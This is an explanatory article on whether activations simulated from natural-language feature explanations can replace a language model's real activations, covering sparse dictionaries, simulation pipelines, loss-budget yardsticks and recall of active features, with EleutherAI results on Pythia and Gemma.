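# How accurate feature explanations must be before simulated activations can replace a language model's real ones

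## How activations are simulated from feature explanations

Interpretability researchers often study language models in terms of features, which are directions in a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally). A feature often corresponds to something a person can name, such as a language or a type of idiom. A dictionary of features for a single layer can contain tens of thousands of entries, sometimes millions, so researchers have other language models write a short explanation of each. To simulate activations, a second model receives a feature's explanation and a text, and predicts how strongly the feature is present at a given word. Once it has done this for every feature, the predictions can replace the original model's activations. If the explanations are good enough, the original model should still predict text about as well as before.

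If simulated activations could replace a model's real ones and leave its predictions intact, this would show that the explanations, together with each feature's direction, account for the model's computation. That would be much stronger evidence than a list of plausible labels, because a label can fit a feature's most striking examples and still miss most of what the feature contributes. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) describe the end goal as rewriting the whole network in a form people can understand. They trace this goal to microscope AI, a proposal to study what a trained network has learned instead of using the network directly. A later proposal, imitative generalisation, extends this by optimising the network jointly with human-readable annotations to find the combination that is most plausible a priori.

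The rewritten layer would be only partly readable, though. Each criterion would be in plain words, but the simulator that applies it to a text is itself a large language model, as opaque as any other.

### What the model computes at each token

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it outputs a probability for each token that could come next. To get there, it keeps one vector of numbers per token and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward block (or multilayer perceptron, MLP), which transforms each token's vector on its own. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, set this out in equations that, without the indices for layer and token, come to:

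$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x, \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Both blocks add to the running vector and never overwrite it, and researchers call that running vector the residual stream. An activation is any vector that the model computes at one layer for one token, whether in the stream or at the output of a block. (The Pythia models, a family of small open models common in this research, run the two blocks side by side on the same input. Nothing in the procedure depends on the difference.)

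### Sparse dictionaries

The individual coordinates of an activation are hard to interpret, because a single neuron typically responds to many unrelated things. The usual account of this, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model has more features to represent than it has dimensions, and lets them overlap. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap by rewriting the activation as a combination of a few features from a very long list. In the version of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an encoder and a decoder do this as follows:

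$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $z$ has one entry per feature. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature a raw score, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 2$, the scores (0.3, 4.1, −1.0, 2.2) become (0, 4.1, 0, 2.2). The resulting number at position $i$, $z_i$, is the activation of feature $i$. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction, column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, by $z_i$, then adds the scaled directions and a constant vector to produce $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ small. Gao and colleagues tested one dictionary with 131,072 features for GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 coordinates.

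Older dictionaries use a ReLU instead of TopK. A ReLU sets only negative scores to zero, so the training loss needs an extra penalty on the size of $z$ to keep the number of active features low. This penalty also shrinks the remaining activations. TopK avoids this shrinkage and fixes the number of active features per token in advance, which is convenient for simulation because the same rule can prune a simulator's predictions.

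A transcoder has the same parts and a different job. It receives the input of a feedforward block and learns to produce the block's output, so it imitates a step of computation where an autoencoder re-expresses a state. Dunefsky and colleagues give it the form

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

and train it to minimise $\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2$ plus the sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose use TopK with $k = 32$ over 32,768 features, and add a linear shortcut from input to output:

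$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

The skip connection improves the imitation of the block, but no feature explanation covers what passes through it, so the explanations don't describe the whole block. The simulator replaces the encoder, $W_1$ and $b_1$, but as the formula stands, $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ still depends on the real input.

The choice of dictionary also determines how much of the model a replacement affects. As *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) points out, a sparse autoencoder can work directly on the residual stream, while a transcoder has to be applied to a particular component, usually a feedforward block. Replacing the residual stream at a token replaces everything that later layers receive from that position at that depth, whereas replacing one block's output leaves the rest of the stream unchanged.

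### From example texts to an explanation

Neither kind of dictionary comes with explanations of its features. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write explanations for GPT-2's neurons, and later pipelines take the same approach to dictionary features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) run the model being explained over 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active. They then show an explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. In an example from a July 2024 post by EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so the feature clearly has to do with idioms.

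Suppose a feature is active on words for the amount of an ingredient in a recipe. The explainer is given passages with marks on "tablespoons" in "three tablespoons of butter" and on "cup" in "a cup of brown sugar", and it writes "units of measurement in recipes". This explanation is reasonable but slightly wrong, because baking times are also measurements in recipes and the feature is inactive on them. The explainer works from passages where the feature is active, and nothing in them points to this exception.

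An explanation can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad because it includes many tokens on which the feature is inactive, while "stop after don't" is too narrow because it leaves out the cases after "won't". How broad an explanation is depends partly on which passages the explainer sees. Paulo and colleagues report that the most strongly active passages tend to produce specific explanations that cover only part of the feature's range, while passages drawn evenly from all levels of activation strength can produce explanations too vague to be useful.

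Explanations can take forms other than English sentences. Gao and colleagues used short token patterns with wildcards, which are much less expressive but take almost no computation to check against a text. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses a structured language that combines patterns of wording and meaning. *SAEVerbalizer* (August 2026) produces explanations differently, by injecting the feature into a language model's internal state and having that model complete a sentence naming the concept.

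None of these methods will work for some features as long as the explanation describes the preceding text. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model more likely to produce words related to reputation, but no simple pattern in the input activates it. Its effect is easy to explain briefly, but to predict the feature's activation from that explanation, a simulator must predict what Gemma is about to write, which is nearly the same task that Gemma performs.

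### From an explanation to a number

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation as a way to grade explanations. Their simulator predicts an activation for every token of a text, and the grade is the correlation between predicted and true values. Correlation is a weak test of whether simulated activations can replace real ones, because if every prediction were twice as large as it should be, the grade would not change, but a vector built from those predictions would be badly off. Gao and colleagues proposed a stricter test, which decodes the simulated activations and measures how well the model then predicts text.

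Paulo and Belrose have the fullest version of simulation from English explanations. To simulate the recipe feature on "cups" in the sentence "Sift two cups of flour with a pinch of salt and rest the dough for ten minutes," they give the simulator, Llama 3 8B Instruct, the feature's explanation and the text "Sift two cups" with the last token marked. They leave out the rest of the sentence because an activation depends only on the text up to its own token. They ask for a whole number from 0 to 9, and tell the simulator that most tokens should have no relation to the explanation and that a 9 is for exact matches. The rating is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the simulator gives each one, rather than the single most likely digit. If the simulator gives 7 a probability of 0.3, 8 a probability of 0.5 and 9 a probability of 0.2, the rating is 2.1 + 4.0 + 1.8 = 7.9.

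A rating of 7.9 is not yet an activation. Features differ in scale and in how often they are active, and in early experiments Llama's ratings followed a very different distribution from the true activations. Paulo and Belrose therefore apply quantile normalisation to each feature separately. If $F_{\text{sim}}$ is the cumulative distribution of the simulator's ratings and $F_{\text{true}}$ that of the real activations, a rating $r$ becomes

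$$\hat{z} = F_{\text{true}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{sim}}(r)\big)$$

In words, the tokens with the highest ratings get the highest real values, in order, until the real nonzero values run out. Suppose the recipe feature is active on 0.1% of all tokens. Then only ratings in the simulator's top 0.1% can turn into anything above zero. With invented numbers, four tokens of the sentence might come out like this:

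| Token | True activation | Rating | Share of tokens rated at least this high | Simulated activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cups | 6.0 | 7.9 | 0.02% | 5.2 |
| flour | 0 | 0.1 | 30% | 0 |
| pinch | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.4% | 0 |
| minutes | 0 | 6.2 | 0.05% | 3.1 |

For their token patterns, Gao and colleagues use a simpler correction. They multiply the simulated values $s$ by $E[sa]/E[s^2]$, the constant that minimizes the mean squared error between the scaled values and the true activations $a$. Both corrections use information from the real activations. This seems a fair concession, since a histogram of a feature's values doesn't show which tokens the feature is active on, but it means that the simulated activations don't come from the explanation alone.

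### Decoding and splicing in

This procedure produces one number for one feature at one token. It is repeated for every other feature, so a dictionary of 32,768 features needs 32,768 ratings to rebuild a single activation. TopK then keeps the 32 largest predictions. If the simulator wrongly assigns large values to a few features, they can displace features that are truly active, even if the simulator correctly predicted that those were active.

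The decoder is unchanged. It scales each surviving feature's direction by the simulated activation and adds up the results. The experimenter then splices the sum into the running model in place of the real activation at that token, and the later layers continue from it. If the recipe feature has direction $d$ and its nonzero predictions survive TopK, the spliced-in vector at "cups" contains $5.2\,d$ where the dictionary would have put $6.0\,d$. At "pinch" the vector is missing $2.5\,d$, and at "minutes" it contains $3.1\,d$ that should not be there. Comparing the model's next-token predictions with those of the untouched model shows how much damage these errors do in combination with the errors on all the other features.

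### Where the errors come from

A perfect simulator would not restore the original model. EleutherAI, in a later post on simulating activations, separates the error that the dictionary makes on its own from the error that simulation adds. Let $a$ be the real activation at the point of replacement, $\hat{a}$ the dictionary's output with the true feature activations, and $\tilde{a}$ its output with the simulated ones. Then

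$$a - \tilde{a} = (a - \hat{a}) + \sum_i (z_i - \hat{z}_i)\,d_i$$

The term $a - \hat{a}$ is what the dictionary fails to reconstruct, and better explanations don't reduce it. The fair baseline for a simulator is therefore usually the model with the dictionary spliced in and the true feature activations kept. Relative to this baseline, the simulator affects only the sum, because the constant vectors and the shortcut term, if there is one, are the same with true and simulated features and cancel out.

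EleutherAI divides the simulator's task into three sub-problems, and the sum splits along the same lines:

$$\sum_i (z_i - \hat{z}_i)\,d_i \;=\; \sum_{\text{missed}} z_i\,d_i \;-\; \sum_{\text{false positives}} \hat{z}_i\,d_i \;+\; \sum_{\text{found}} (z_i - \hat{z}_i)\,d_i$$

The simulator has to find the active features, which it failed to do at "pinch". The share of active features it finds is its recall, or sensitivity. It also has to leave the inactive features at zero, as it did at "flour" but not at "minutes". The share of inactive features it leaves at zero is its specificity. Finally, it has to get the values right for the active features it finds, as it nearly did at "cups".

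In practice, the sub-problems depend on each other. A stricter cut-off on the ratings would have removed the false positive at "minutes", but it would also make the simulator miss some features that it now finds. Experimenters can still study each sub-problem separately by giving the simulator the correct answers to the others. For example, EleutherAI tests the prediction of values only on features already known to be active. This is much easier than the real task, because a simulator that had to replace the encoder would not be told which features are active.

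## How much loss increase counts as large

Splicing substitute activations into a model almost always makes its predictions worse, so the case for simulated activations depends on how much worse is still acceptable. An error budget fixes that amount in advance. It is a permitted increase in loss, and every source of error has to fit inside it. Write $L_{\text{clean}}$ for the loss of the untouched model, $L_{\text{dict}}$ for the loss with the dictionary's reconstruction spliced in and the true feature activations kept, and $L_{\text{sim}}$ for the loss with simulated activations. The total increase then splits exactly:

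$$L_{\text{sim}} - L_{\text{clean}} = (L_{\text{dict}} - L_{\text{clean}}) + (L_{\text{sim}} - L_{\text{dict}})$$

The dictionary alone accounts for $L_{\text{dict}} - L_{\text{clean}}$ of the loss increase, and the simulator's errors account for the rest. The simulator's share is harder to divide among missed features, false positives and wrong values, because these errors add up as vectors but the later layers respond to them nonlinearly. Two errors that would each raise the loss by 0.05 alone might raise it by 0.07 together, or by 0.2.

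### Four yardsticks

The loss itself is the cross-entropy of the model's next-token predictions. Over a text of $T$ tokens,

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Loss is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. It is easier to interpret as perplexity, $e^{L}$, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. An increase of $\Delta L$ nats multiplies perplexity by $e^{\Delta L}$, so 0.08 nats raises it by about 8% and 0.16 nats by about 17%. Starting from a perplexity of 20, these increases would give 21.7 and 23.5.

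Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two models' whole distributions over the vocabulary, averaged over positions:

$$\text{KL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{v} p_{\text{clean}}(v \mid t)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{clean}}(v \mid t)}{p_{\text{spliced}}(v \mid t)}$$

Suppose the original model gives "butter" a probability of 0.4, "oil" 0.4 and "salt" 0.2, and the spliced model swaps the probabilities of "oil" and "salt". If the text continues with "butter", the loss is unchanged, but the KL divergence at that token is 0.14 nats. A replacement can therefore leave the model about as good at predicting text while changing what it predicts. KL divergence is the stricter measure of whether the explanations account for this particular model's computation.

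Neither number comes with a natural scale, so researchers often report the share of loss recovered relative to an ablation, in which they replace the activation with a fixed vector that has nothing to do with the text:

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses the zero vector for the ablation, so a dictionary that always outputs zero scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%. Rearranging the formula gives $\Delta L = (1-R)(L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{clean}})$. At a score of 98%, the loss increase is therefore 2% of the increase caused by the ablation, which can be a small or large number of nats.

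The remaining yardstick is the amount of pretraining that would give the same loss. It relies on a curve that researchers fit to training runs of different sizes. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) uses

$$L(F) = A F^{-\alpha} + L_\infty$$

where $F$ is training compute, $A$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants, and $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. That paper uses the curve to estimate how much compute one architecture needs to match another. The same algebra converts the cost of a splice. A model that lost $\Delta L$ nats is level with one trained on a fraction

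$$\frac{F_{\text{eq}}}{F_{\text{full}}} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{clean}} - L_\infty}{L_{\text{clean}} + \Delta L - L_\infty}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

of the compute. Since $\alpha$ is usually well below 1, the exponent is large and small losses become expensive. With the invented values $\alpha = 0.15$ and $L_{\text{clean}} - L_\infty = 0.8$, an increase of 0.1 nats leaves 46% of the compute, and 0.33 nats leaves 10%.

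### The yardsticks disagree

Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the network, using passages of 64 tokens. Splicing its reconstruction into GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, but the resulting loss was what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same increase in loss can therefore look very small or very large, depending on the measure.

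Both figures can be right because zeroing the residual stream leaves the later layers with no information about the text, which makes the baseline loss very high. A model that guesses uniformly among 100,000 tokens has a loss of 11.5 nats. If zeroing the stream raised GPT-4's loss by, say, 10 nats, the missing 1.8% would be 0.18 nats, and reducing loss by that much late in training takes a great deal of compute. Gao and colleagues proposed the compute comparison because even a poor reconstruction scores well relative to such a bad baseline.

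KL can also disagree with the recovered share. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 32,768 features for four models of roughly one billion parameters, at about 85% of each model's depth. Each model's own dictionary recovered between 94% and 97% of the loss relative to a mean ablation, with KL divergences between 0.19 and 0.40 nats. If the next tokens were drawn from the original model's predictions, divergences of that size would raise perplexity by 20% to 49%. They also trained a single dictionary shared by all four models, which can encode a text with one model and decode the features into another's activations. Compared with using the target model's own features, this lowered the recovered share by only about 1.5 percentage points but roughly doubled the KL divergence.

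For Pythia 160M, Paulo and Belrose compared the loss increase with the losses of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. With the true feature activations kept, their transcoder for the sixth layer's feedforward block raised the model's loss to that of a checkpoint trained on 25% of the data. Their autoencoder on the residual stream at the same layer raised it to about that of a checkpoint trained on 10%. These estimates are coarse because the checkpoints' losses on the test passages didn't fall steadily over training. They also aren't interchangeable with the GPT-4 figure, because they measure training data for a single model, whereas a model that reaches a given loss with less compute might also be a different size.

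### Why the choice of ablation matters

Zeroing one feedforward block is much milder than zeroing the residual stream. Pythia 160M has 12 layers with two blocks each, so removing one leaves 23. Paulo and Belrose found that zeroing the sixth layer's feedforward block reduced the model to about the level of a checkpoint trained on 10–15% of the data. Their residual-stream autoencoder therefore did about as much damage as deleting a feedforward block, even with every feature activation correct.

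The same loss increase can give very different recovered shares at the two sites. A splice that raises loss by 0.1 nats recovers 99% if ablation raises it by 10 nats, but 75% if ablation raises it by 0.4. For a single block in a small model, though, zero ablation is a weak baseline in another sense, because the model predicts text fairly well without the block. The zero vector carries no information about the text, so a simulation that only matches it has contributed nothing, and one that narrowly beats it has contributed very little.

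Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a dataset. Like zeroing, this removes everything specific to the text, but it keeps the constant part of the activation, which the later layers adapted to during training. Zeroing removes the constant part too, so some of the loss increase it causes comes from giving the later layers an input unlike any they had in training. Mean ablation usually raises the loss less, so the same splice scores lower against it. If zeroing raises the loss by 10 nats and mean ablation raises it by 5, a splice that raises it by 0.1 nats scores 99% against zeroing and 98% against mean ablation. Percentages from the two methods therefore shouldn't be ranked together.

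For simulation, a simulator that marks every feature inactive would be a more natural baseline than either. The decoder then outputs its constant vector, plus the shortcut term if there is one. In Paulo and Belrose's transcoder, this constant is initialized to the block's average output, so having no active features is not equivalent to outputting a vector of zeros.

### What a dictionary costs at one layer

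*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) has the widest set of comparable losses in nats. Delisle and Tan replaced the residual stream after a middle layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction, keeping 64 active features per token. The perplexity column below is converted from their figures.

| Model | Layer (of total) | Features | Clean loss (nats) | Loss increase (nats) | Perplexity increase |
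|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 7 of 12 | 3,072 | 3.96 | 0.081 | 8% |
| Pythia 70M | 4 of 6 | 2,048 | 4.54 | 0.176 | 19% |
| Pythia 160M | 7 of 12 | 3,072 | 3.95 | 0.159 | 17% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 13 of 24 | 8,192 | 3.19 | 0.108 | 11% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 17 of 32 | 16,384 | 2.97 | 0.238 | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 of 32 | 16,384 | 2.73 | 0.089 | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15 of 28 | 14,336 | 2.51 | 0.115 | 12% |
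| Gemma 2 2B | 14 of 26 | 9,216 | 3.11 | 0.089 | 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22 of 42 | 14,336 | 2.88 | 0.080 | 8% |

These are small dictionaries, with four features for each dimension of the activation, and Delisle and Tan trained them on only 5 million tokens. Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion tokens and 32,768 features for Pythia 160M. Larger dictionaries with more training would probably raise the loss less. But both the training and the test text came from Wikipedia articles, and reconstructing activations is easier on text like the training data than on everything the model can read. Each figure also comes from a single training run and about 18,000 predictions. The table is good evidence that a loss increase of around 0.1 nats is ordinary for a modest dictionary at one layer, but not for deciding which model is easiest to decompose.

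The two results for Pythia 160M come from neighbouring layers, so an increase of 0.16 nats and a setback to 10% of the training data may describe similar damage. The dictionaries and texts differ too much to be sure, but the match is at least consistent with the compute formula, in which a small increase in loss corresponds to a large drop in compute.

Reconstruction error is no substitute for measuring the loss. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a few tokens have such large activations that 99.9% of the variance lies along one direction. The dictionary explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. When Delisle and Tan kept the dominant direction unchanged and trained a new dictionary on the rest, Qwen's loss increase fell from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. In the other eight models, the same change reduced the loss increase by 1% to 11%. So part of the loss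 budget a dictionary uses can be due to flawed training, and better training can recover that part.

### When a few tokens dominate

All the conversions above require the mean increase in loss. Paulo and Belrose instead report the median absolute change in loss. They use a median because the changes have a heavy tail, with the loss barely changing on most tokens and changing enormously on a few. Because they take absolute values, a token that the model predicts better after the splice also counts as damage.

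The mean and median change in loss can differ greatly. If loss falls by 0.1 nats on 50 of 100 tokens, rises by 0.1 on 48 and rises by 6 on the other two, the mean increase is 0.118 nats, the median change is zero and the median absolute change is 0.1. If loss on those two tokens rises by 12 nats instead, the mean roughly doubles, to 0.238, and both medians stay the same.

The mean loss increase is the right quantity for an error budget, because loss adds up over tokens and a replacement that ruins one prediction in fifty does real harm. But estimating the mean reliably takes many tokens. Paulo and Belrose tested one prediction per passage, with 10,000 passages for the transcoder and 1,000 for the autoencoder, and a few very large increases can largely determine the mean of a sample of 1,000. The median is more stable and is a reasonable way to compare two replacements with similar tails.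 However, it can't be used in the perplexity or compute formulas, and it isn't directly comparable to the increases in the table.

### What is left for simulation

Suppose replacing one layer may raise perplexity by at most 10%, which is a loss increase of 0.095 nats. In five of the nine models in the table, the dictionary alone exceeds that limit. In the other four, the simulator can add about 0.015 nats in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 9B, and 0.006 or 0.007 in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. If the limit is 20%, or 0.182 nats, the simulator can add 0.10 nats in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 9B and 0.02 in Pythia 160M, and only Pythia 6.9B is still over the limit.

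A better dictionary would leave more of the allowed loss increase for simulation errors, but the dictionary that adds the least loss isn't necessarily the best one to simulate. Allowing more active features per token improves the reconstruction but gives the simulator more features to find. In Delisle and Tan's tests on GPT-2, going from 64 to 128 active features cut the unexplained variance outside the dominant direction from 14.9% to 11.3%. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 autoencoders and found that the Matryoshka design recovered less loss than some others at the same sparsity but was better at isolating separate concepts. If cleaner concepts are easier to explain, it could make sense to accept more loss from the dictionary to reduce the loss from simulation, though that comparison didn't test simulation.

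With perfectly simulated features from Paulo and Belrose's transcoder, Pythia 160M would match the loss of a checkpoint trained on about 25% of the data, while with a block of zeros it matches one trained on 10–15%. Any benefit from explanations at that layer must fall within this range.

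## Recall: how many active features can be missed

A simulator can use up its whole share of the loss budget by missing active features, even if it never marks an inactive feature as active and gets the value right for every feature it does mark. How many it can miss depends on which ones. Missing half of them might do modest damage, but missing a single strong one might ruin the prediction, so average recall alone is a poor guide to the damage.

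### Recall per token and per feature

Let $A_t$ be the set of features that are truly active at token $t$, and $P_t$ the set that the simulator marks as active. The recall at that token is

$$r_t = \frac{|A_t \cap P_t|}{|A_t|}$$

Recall for a single feature is how often the simulator detects it on tokens where it is truly active. This is the natural measure for grading an explanation, which EleutherAI treats as a classifier that should identify most of the text where its feature is active. But a splice replaces the activation at one token, so the damage depends on which of that token's active features the simulator finds.

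Recall averaged over features can differ widely from recall over all activations when some features are much more common than others. Suppose a test text has one feature that is active on 1,000 tokens and nine rare features that are active on 10 tokens each. The simulator finds the common feature 20% of the time and the rare ones 90% of the time. Its recall averaged over features is 83%, but it finds only 281 of the 1,090 activations, or 26%. A dictionary's explanations can therefore have good average grades even when the simulator misses most of the activations in ordinary text.

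### What a missed feature costs

Averaging over tokens fixes the problem with common features, but it still counts a barely active feature as much as a very strong one. The error that missed features leave in the spliced-in vector is the sum of their directions, each scaled by its true activation. If every direction has length 1, the squared size of that error is

$$\Big\|\sum_{\text{missed}} z_i\,d_i\Big\|^2 = \sum_{\text{missed}} z_i^2 + \sum_{\substack{i \neq j \\ \text{missed}}} z_i z_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

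When the directions are nearly orthogonal, the second sum is small and each missed feature costs about its squared activation. Missing one feature with an activation of 6 then costs as much as missing 36 features with an activation of 1. A better measure of recall weights each feature accordingly:

$$r_t^{\,w} = \frac{\sum_{\text{found}} z_i^2}{\sum_{\text{active}} z_i^2}$$

If the simulator has the right values and no false positives, this equals the explained share. The explained share is the fraction of the summed squared activations that the simulated values account for.

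An invented example shows how far the two measures can diverge. A token has 50 active features, and each feature's squared activation is 1 divided by its rank, so the strongest has 1, the second ½, and the last 1/50. The squared activations sum to about 4.5.

| Features the simulator finds | Plain recall | Recall weighted by squared activation |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest 5 | 10% | 51% |
| The strongest 10 | 20% | 65% |
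| The strongest 20 | 40% | 80% |
| A random 20 | 40% | 40% on average |
| All except the strongest | 98% | 78% |

Finding 49 of the 50 features but missing the strongest is slightly worse than finding only the top 20. A random choice of features keeps 52% on average when it includes the strongest feature and 32% when it doesn't.

Even 80% recall could add substantial error. The GPT-2 dictionary that Delisle and Tan trained with 64 active features left 14.9% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. If missed features removed a fifth of what such a dictionary captures, the squared error would roughly double, assuming that the two sources of error don't overlap and that squared feature activations are a reasonable proxy for variance.

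Assuming that feature directions are nearly orthogonal can also understate the error, because features active on the same token are often related and their directions may lean the same way. Suppose a simulator misses 30 features with equal activations, and the cosine between any two of their directions is 0.05. These small overlaps add up over 435 pairs, making the squared error $1 + 29 \times 0.05 = 2.45$ times the simple sum.

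### Keeping only some of Gemma's features

EleutherAI tested how much the choice of features matters in Gemma 2 9B, using a dictionary for layer 11 with about 131,000 features, of which around 50 are active at any given time. The test needs no explanations or simulator. The researchers first spliced in the dictionary's full reconstruction at every token in 100 sequences of 64 tokens each, and recorded the cross-entropy and KL divergence as a baseline. They then repeated this with only a fixed number of the active features, either the strongest or a random sample.

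Keeping fewer than half of the active features, strongest first, was enough to recover a large part of the cross-entropy. Keeping only the strongest 20%, about 10 per token, brought KL divergence to the same order of magnitude as with the full dictionary. When the features were chosen at random, both measures recovered much more slowly, and most of the active features were needed. Weighting by squared activation predicts this difference.

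"The same order of magnitude" is a loose standard, though. KL divergences of 0.2 and 0.9 nats would both meet it, but they correspond to perplexity increases of 22% and 146%. For this reason, EleutherAI considers the match insufficient and expects the truncated model to perform significantly worse. It suggests running the spliced model on benchmarks as a better test, but left that for later work.

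Gao and colleagues found something similar when they changed the number of active features in autoencoders they had already trained. They call a code progressive if its strongest features alone give a reasonable approximation of the vector and adding the rest in order of strength gradually improves it. Their TopK autoencoders had this property up to the number of active features used in training. Using slightly more features than that still reduced the squared error, but using many more increased it substantially. Training on a mix of two sparsity levels removed the problem but slightly reduced accuracy at the original level.

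Dropping the weakest features degrades the reconstruction gradually, but converting that into a loss increase is harder. Gao and colleagues found that squared error and loss followed a clean power law when they varied only the size of the dictionary. The relationship broke when they changed the number of active features after training, which is what discarding features from a finished dictionary does. Weighted recall is therefore a good guide to which features matter most, but not a reliable way to estimate the loss increase in nats.

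### How many features explanations find

The keep-the-strongest test starts with the strongest features already identified. EleutherAI next measured how well explanations can be used to identify them. The simulator, Llama 3.1 8B in most runs, received an explanation and a 32-token sequence from the web-text dataset RedPajama-V2, and predicted whether the feature was active on the last token. For each sequence, it judged every active feature and 1,000 randomly chosen inactive ones. Longer sequences didn't change the results much.

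The table gives average recall over more than 1,000 prompts, with the range for the middle half of the prompts in parentheses. AUC is the chance that the simulator rates a random active feature above a random inactive one, so it doesn't depend on the cut-off.

| Simulator | Passages behind the explanations | Score in the prompt | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Strongest only | None | 0.34 (0.22–0.44) | 0.80 |
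| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | Strongest only | None | 0.28 (0.18–0.36) | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All activation levels | None | 0.42 (0.28–0.54) | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | All activation levels | None | 0.44 (0.29–0.56) | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All activation levels | Detection | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All activation levels | Fuzzing | 0.58 (0.44–0.71) | 0.84 |

Without scores in the prompt, every variant misses more than half of the active features on average. Explanations written from passages at all activation levels do better than those written from only the most strongly activating passages, probably because they are broader. Fine-tuning made recall worse, which EleutherAI attributes partly to class imbalance. Inactive examples far outnumber active ones, so a model trained on them can do well by answering "inactive" more often. The fine-tuned simulator was slightly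 better at ranking features than the same model without fine-tuning, but less likely to call a feature active.

The largest gain came from giving the simulator scores for the quality of each explanation. The scores come from two tests that Paulo and colleagues designed. In detection, a language model reads an explanation and picks out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model sees passages with marked tokens and judges whether the feature is active on those tokens. A simulator given a low score can take the explanation less literally. However, computing the scores requires passages with known activations.

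Llama 8B with scores in its prompt had higher recall than Llama 70B without them (0.58 against 0.44), even though the 70B model is nearly nine times as large. But the two separate active from inactive features equally well, with an AUC of 0.84, and the 8B model had slightly lower specificity. Much of the difference in recall therefore probably reflects how readily each simulator labels a feature active. Part of the gain is real, though, because adding scores to the 8B model's prompt raised its recall without lowering its specificity.

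These figures are much lower than the scores the same kind of explanation gets when researchers grade it. EleutherAI cites a balanced accuracy of 76% for detection, the task of telling activating passages from non-activating ones. Detection is easier than simulation because the grader only has to recognise that a feature is active somewhere in the passage, while a simulator has to decide whether it is active on a particular token. Even so, features with higher detection or fuzzing scores had higher recall in the Gemma test, although the relationship wasn't linear. Paulo and Belrose found the same link for their transcoder on Pythia 160M.

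EleutherAI also checked whether the simulator's wrong features were close to the right ones. The researchers paired the predicted features with the truly active ones to maximize the average cosine similarity between their directions. Even with this generous matching, they saw no sign that the simulator was systematically picking similar features. Replacing a missed feature with another that has the same activation $z$ reduces the error only if the cosine similarity $c$ between their directions is above 0.5, because the squared error is $2z^2(1-c)$ with the replacement and $z^2$ if the feature is left out.

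### Would a newer simulator do better?

EleutherAI's post *Partially rewriting an LLM in natural language* is undated, but its experiments probably date from late 2024. It describes the explanation pipeline of October 2024 as the group's most recent work, and the fuller replacement attempt on Pythia followed in January 2025. Nobody appears to have published a rerun with a simulator from 2025 or 2026. Paulo and Belrose's 2026 conference paper, *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, cites only their own 2025 attempt at replacing activations this way, whose results it describes as mostly negative.

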